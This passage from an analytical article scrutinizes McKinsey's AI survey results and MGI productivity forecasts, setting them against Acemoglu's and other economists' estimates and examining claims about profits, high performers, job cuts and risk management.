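MGI has since published a European counterpart, which McKinsey's *The week’s highlights* introduces with a finding about skills rather than a dollar figure. The firm's strategy practice is more cautious in *AI productivity gains and the performance paradox* (2026), which found that "sustained impact on performance is elusive" because most companies use AI to speed up existing work without reorganizing it. According to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*,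 the authors compare this to factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but left the machines where they were. The slow start in the 2018 simulation is based on much the same idea.

### Acemoglu's much lower estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, published the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States (output from a given amount of labor and capital) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. The method is a single multiplication:

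productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks

Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI in 23 percent of those within a decade, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools had found average labor savings of 27 percent. Labor is a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. Averaged over all tasks, the saving is 0.66 percent (4.6 percent of 14.4 percent). He then lowered this to about 0.53 percent because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Including the extra investment that AI would attract, he expected GDP to rise by roughly 1 percent over the decade.

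Most of the disagreement with MGI is over how much work machines will affect and how much of the labor cost of that work they will save. MGI's 2025 estimate counts the full pay for 27 percent of working hours. Acemoglu's numbers imply a saving of 27 percent on 4.6 percent of tasks, or 1.2 percent of labor costs. MGI's figure is about 22 times as large because it covers nearly six times as much work and counts the whole wage for that work, which makes the saving rate nearly four times as high. Part of the gap is due to scope, since MGI includes robots and older software. For the share that MGI attributes to generative AI, the gap is about tenfold.

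Neither set of premises looks right today. Acemoglu's 23 percent is probably too low because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom system, and a general-purpose chatbot costs far less to try. The 27 percent savings figure is probably too low as well, because it comes from tools that are several generations old. MGI treats the whole wage for an automated hour as a gain, although the machine also costs money. Acemoglu left out new products and scientific discoveries, which he thought would add little within ten years. MGI counted product innovation in 2018 but excluded new product categories in 2023.

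Other economists have since used the same formula with different inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), obtained a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's rate. Their range, 0.07 to 1.24, runs roughly from Acemoglu's result to MGI's 2018 estimate of 1.2 points of GDP growth. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024). Reasonable choices of inputs can therefore change the formula's result more than tenfold.

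Careless comparisons exaggerate the gap between McKinsey's and Acemoglu's estimates. The Next Web describes a "hundredfold difference" between McKinsey's $4.4 trillion and Acemoglu's 0.5 percent. But world output was about $100 trillion in 2022, so $4.4 trillion is 4.4 percent of it, or about nine times Acemoglu's figure. In his paper, Acemoglu also quotes McKinsey's $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion as a possible boost from generative AI, though most of that sum comes from older kinds of AI.

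According to The Next Web, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis measured 1.9 percent of excess cumulative productivity growth in the United States since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI caused more than about a third of that, its contribution may already exceed Acemoglu's total for the whole decade. Three years at the 2023 report's rate for generative AI would give between 0.3 and 1.8 percent, so the same data fit McKinsey's projection even if AI caused only a sixth of the excess. But productivity also rises for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody has yet convincingly separated AI's effect from the rest. Stanford HAI calls the evidence for the economy as a whole "early and mixed".

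## What respondents report about profits, jobs and risks

In 2026, 37 percent of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with at least some of their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of operating profit). The share was 39 percent the year before, a difference that chance could explain. About 6 percent were AI high performers in each year. More organizations had scaled their use of AI by 2026, but the share of respondents crediting it with profits had not grown.

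### The profit figures over time

The questions in earlier editions differ too much to compare today's 6 percent directly with the higher shares reported then. In 2020, McKinsey reported that 22 percent of respondents credited AI with more than 5 percent of EBIT, and in 2021 it put the share at 27 percent.

| Edition | What respondents reported | Share | Group, as McKinsey describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
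| 2020 | More than 5% of EBIT from AI | 22% | AI users |
| 2021 | At least 5% of EBIT from AI | 27% | AI users |
| 2022 | At least 5% of EBIT from AI | About 25% | AI users |
| 2025 | Any effect of AI on EBIT | 39% | Respondents |
| 2025 | At least 5% of EBIT, and "significant" value | About 6% | Respondents |
| 2026 | Any positive contribution to EBIT | 37% | Respondents |
| 2026 | At least 5% of EBIT, and "significant" value | About 6% | All respondents |

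In 2020 about half of the respondents worked for organizations that used AI, and McKinsey asked only them about AI's effects. As a share of everyone surveyed, the 22 percent becomes 11 percent, and the 27 percent from 2021 becomes 15 percent.

The recent 6 percent leaves out respondents who credit AI with 5 percent or more of EBIT but don't call its value significant, and McKinsey doesn't publish their number. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), in *The state of AI in 2025*, wrote that most of the 39 percent put AI's share of EBIT below 5 percent. So between 6 and 19 percent of all respondents put it at 5 percent or more. Both older figures fall inside that range, so the data don't show whether that group grew or shrank.

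Among AI users, the share has probably fallen since 2021, because even the top of the range equals only about 22 percent of users. That doesn't necessarily mean any organization gained less, since many more organizations now count as AI users, some perhaps only because they use a chatbot.

Even the base of the latest figures is unclear. Tinkoff and colleagues describe the high performers as 6 percent of "all respondents", but the 92 high performers are 5.4 percent of the full sample and 6.0 percent of the AI users. Weighting by GDP could explain the difference, or "all respondents" could be a mistake for AI users.

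Respondents may also lack the information to judge AI's effect on profit. A manager has to estimate what the profit would have been without AI, which is hard even with full access to the accounts. In 2025, 26 percent of AI users said they didn't know whether AI had affected profitability. McKinsey asked that year's question about AI budgets only of respondents who knew their organization's operating budget, which was 1,198 of the 1,753 AI users. That group included 100 of the 109 high performers, so the other nine had apparently credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit without knowing the operating budget.

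### More productive people, unchanged profits

In 2026, McKinsey asked the roughly 1,490 respondents who use AI in their jobs whether it had improved their own productivity, and 80 percent said it had. The question did not cover the size of the improvement, so someone who saves ten minutes a week counts the same as someone who saves a day.

Saved time raises profit only if the employer sells more or spends less as a result, and AI costs money. One in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. Among high performers, 18 percent reported such limits on software coding agents, three times the share among other respondents.

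Results for single business functions look better than those for whole organizations. In 2026, 41 percent of respondents whose organizations used AI in supply chain management said it had cut costs there, and 37 percent of those using it in marketing and sales reported higher revenue. The charts don't show a net effect because they leave out respondents who reported cost increases.

These figures are much lower than the year before. The share reporting cost savings in software engineering fell from 56 to 33 percent, and the share reporting revenue gains in marketing and sales fell from 67 to 37 percent. But McKinsey had changed the question. Until 2025 it asked about individual use cases and combined the answers for each function, while in 2026 it asked about the function directly. Under the old method, a marketing department with one successful project and three unsuccessful ones might well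 have counted as a gain. The drop is therefore weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that the older, higher figures depended heavily on how McKinsey asked.

Journalists have interpreted the unchanged 37 percent differently. FM Magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* presents it as stability. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* describes AI as "finally paying off" in its headline, although the article notes that the share hasn't moved.

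### What the answers could be worth in money

McKinsey doesn't publish an average gain, but an illustration with invented gains shows what the answers allow. Suppose the 6 percent who are high performers get 10 percent of their EBIT from AI, and the other 31 percent who report an effect get 2 percent. The average across all respondents is then

0.06 × 10% + 0.31 × 2% = 1.2%

The average is about 0.5 percent if the gains are 5 and 0.5 percent, and 2.4 percent if they are 20 and 4 percent. All three versions are consistent with the published answers, although the highest average is more than five times the lowest.

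None of these figures can be converted into dollars, because the average gives a company that earns $1 million the same weight as one that earns $10 billion. If the high performers' companies earned 1 percent of all the profits in the sample, their 10 percent would add 0.1 percent to the total. If they earned 30 percent, it would add 3 percent. McKinsey doesn't publish the data needed to tell which is closer. MGI's trillion-dollar estimates also don't measure profit.

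Flat results are consistent with MGI's 2018 simulation, in which most of the benefits come late in the decade. On the invented S-curve used earlier to explain that model, the share of companies rises only from 8 to 12 percent between 2025 and 2026, a change that could easily be too small to detect in a survey of this size.

Some outside evidence also points to a delay. The May 2026 version of *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* covers 734 US corporate executives surveyed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" and find a productivity paradox, which they think probably reflects revenue that is slow to arrive. That explanation is plausible, but it will be much harder to accept if the share reporting a profit effect is still near 37 percent in 2029.

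A larger survey by economists found even less effect so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

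Profit and productivity differ, but AI is unlikely to have raised profits at more than a third of companies while changing productivity at only a tenth. More likely, McKinsey reaches more AI enthusiasts, or its respondents attribute gains to AI more readily.

### The advice drawn from high performers

McKinsey compares the high performers with the other respondents and presents their habits as lessons. In 2026 nearly three-quarters of the high performers said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. They were also twice as likely to say that senior leaders were committed to AI and that their organizations had defined ways to measure its effects.

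An executive deciding whether to follow this advice needs to know what share of organizations that redesign their workflows become high performers. If the survey weights are ignored, about 68 high performers and 357 other respondents reported a redesign. High performers were therefore 16 percent of those who reported a redesign, compared with about 2 percent of those who did not. The difference is large, but five out of six respondents who reported a redesign were still not high performers.

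The redesign may not have caused the difference either. McKinsey selects high performers by their results and then looks for what they have in common, so their habits could be effects of success. Profitable companies can afford more AI. In 2025, more than a third of high performers said their organizations spent over 20 percent of their digital budgets on it, about five times the share of others. In the 2020 survey, high performers were nearly twice as likely as others to report overall EBIT growth of at least 10 percent, and they more often rated their top executives as very effective. They seem to have been strong companies in general, and good management could explain both the profits and the AI practices.

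The same person reports both the results and the practices. Whether senior leaders show "true ownership" of AI projects is a matter of opinion, and a manager who thinks AI is producing value will probably judge the leaders more favorably. Singla and colleagues found that every management practice they tested was associated with higher value from AI, as one would expect if general satisfaction influenced all the answers. Their relative weights analysis of 31 variables divides the credit among practices that tend to occur together. It can be used to rank the practices, but not to separate causes from effects.

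The definition of a high performer has also changed. From 2020 to 2022, a company had to attribute at least 20 percent of its EBIT to AI, and McKinsey put the share of high performers at about 8 percent. The threshold is now 5 percent, but the company must also report significant value from AI. The advice from 2021 and 2026 therefore comes from different kinds of companies, and the latest group has only 92 members.

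McKinsey could run a better test with data it already has. Among the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, it could check whether those who reported a redesign in the first year were more likely to report a new profit gain in the second. That would at least look at redesigns reported before the profit gains. The result would be rough, because at 6 percent, only about 33 of the 552 would be high performers.

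McKinsey has an interest in the answer. In a signed commentary in the 2025 edition, Bryce Hall, an associate partner, notes that the ten leading practices include all six elements of McKinsey's "Rewired" playbook for digital and AI transformations. McKinsey chose which practices to ask about, which makes the match less impressive.

However, McKinsey listed the flat 37 percent among its key takeaways, which a company interested only in promoting AI would be unlikely to do. But a finding that most companies fail to profit, while a few succeed by following certain practices, is also good advertising for a consultancy. The web version by Tinkoff and colleagues promotes a McKinsey webinar on the costs of AI agents, and the promotion begins with the statement that most organizations "have yet to see significant results". McKinsey's commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt its advice than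 to doubt its percentages.

### Job cuts expected and reported

Respondents' predictions about jobs can be checked, which is rare, because McKinsey asked what they expected and a year later asked what had happened. In 2025, 32 percent of AI users expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce by at least 3 percent within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported such a cut. Two-thirds reported little or no change, which only 43 percent had predicted.

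Respondents also overestimated growth. Thirteen percent had expected AI to add at least 3 percent to the workforce, and 8 percent reported that it had. So respondents expected AI to change the size of the workforce more than it did, in both directions. The second survey came ten or eleven months after the first, so it may have missed a few late cuts, but that can't explain a gap this large.

Respondents now expect larger cuts than those in 2025 did, and 39 percent expect some cuts in the coming year. The published answers come in bands, such as a decrease of 3 to 10 percent, so a rough average can be estimated by using the middle of each band and 25 percent for the open-ended ones. By this method, respondents in 2025 expected a net fall of about 2 percent. Those in 2026 reported a net fall of a little under 1 percent and expect about 3 percent in the coming year.

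The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that employment would fall by only 0.7 percent over three years. Employees in the same study instead expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Company size may explain part of the difference between the executives' forecast and McKinsey's results. Baslandze and colleagues found that larger companies anticipated cuts while smaller ones expected modest gains, and McKinsey's sample leans towards large organizations.

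The 39 percent figure is weak evidence that large cuts will come in 2027. If respondents overestimate cuts as much as they did last time, about 17 percent will report them a year from now. Large cuts are still possible, since AI systems have improved quickly and agents are spreading.

### Which risks organizations manage

McKinsey has asked about the risks of AI since 2019. At first it asked AI users which risks they considered relevant and which their organizations were working to mitigate. Cybersecurity led both lists. In both 2019 and 2020, 62 percent called it relevant, while the share working on it rose from 48 to 51 percent. The share working on explainability (being able to say how a model reaches its decisions) rose from 19 to 25 percent. In 2020, only 24 percent considered equity and fairness relevant, and 14 percent were working on it. Stanford's AI Index for 2021 used these results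 to argue that companies were doing little about the ethical problems of AI.

The answers then hardly changed for years. In 2021, the most common reason respondents gave for not mitigating risks was that they lacked the capacity to deal with all of them. Among those with lower returns from AI, 29 percent said they were unclear about how exposed they were to AI risks. In 2022, McKinsey reported no substantial increase since 2019 in work to mitigate any AI risk, even though organizations were using more kinds of AI. In 2023 and 2024, McKinsey asked only about the risks of generative AI, so those answers are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

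When McKinsey asked the general question again in 2025, respondents reported working on an average of four risks, up from two in 2022. Some of that increase may come from a longer list of options. The most commonly managed risk in 2025 was inaccuracy, at 54 percent. It was not an option in 2020 or 2021, and it alone adds about half a risk to the average. But McKinsey also found increases for older options such as privacy and regulatory compliance, so some of the growth is probably real.

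In the 2025 edition, 51 percent of AI users said their organizations had experienced at least one negative consequence of AI, and nearly a third of respondents reported one caused by inaccuracy. Explainability caused the second most problems but was not among the risks organizations most often managed.

In 2026 McKinsey split cybersecurity into two risks, AI-driven social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities. High performers were much more likely than others to report working on technical vulnerabilities and on unauthorized or unintended actions, which matter more as agents act on their own. Even so, no more than 56 percent of either group reported working on any single risk. Tinkoff and colleagues give no new figure for harm, so readers can't tell from the survey whether the extra work has helped.

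A company can say it is "working to mitigate" a risk whether it has only set up a committee or tests every model before release. Singla and colleagues found that organizations were more likely to be managing a risk if it had already harmed them, so reported mitigation is better read as a sign of past harm than of safety.

The same caution applies to high performers, who in 2025 reported both more safeguards and more harm, especially involving intellectual property and regulation. They also said they had deployed twice as many AI use cases as others, and this wider use alone may explain why they listed more risks and incidents. If every use case had a 10 percent chance of causing trouble, an organization with five would have a 41 percent chance of at least one incident, and an organization with ten would have a 65 percent chance.

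These risks also matter for MGI's estimates. The 2018 simulation left out ethics and cybersecurity, while the 2023 report made the economic gains from generative AI conditional on managing its risks. The survey can't be used to subtract the cost of harm from these estimates, because McKinsey asks whether AI has caused harm but not how much the harm cost.
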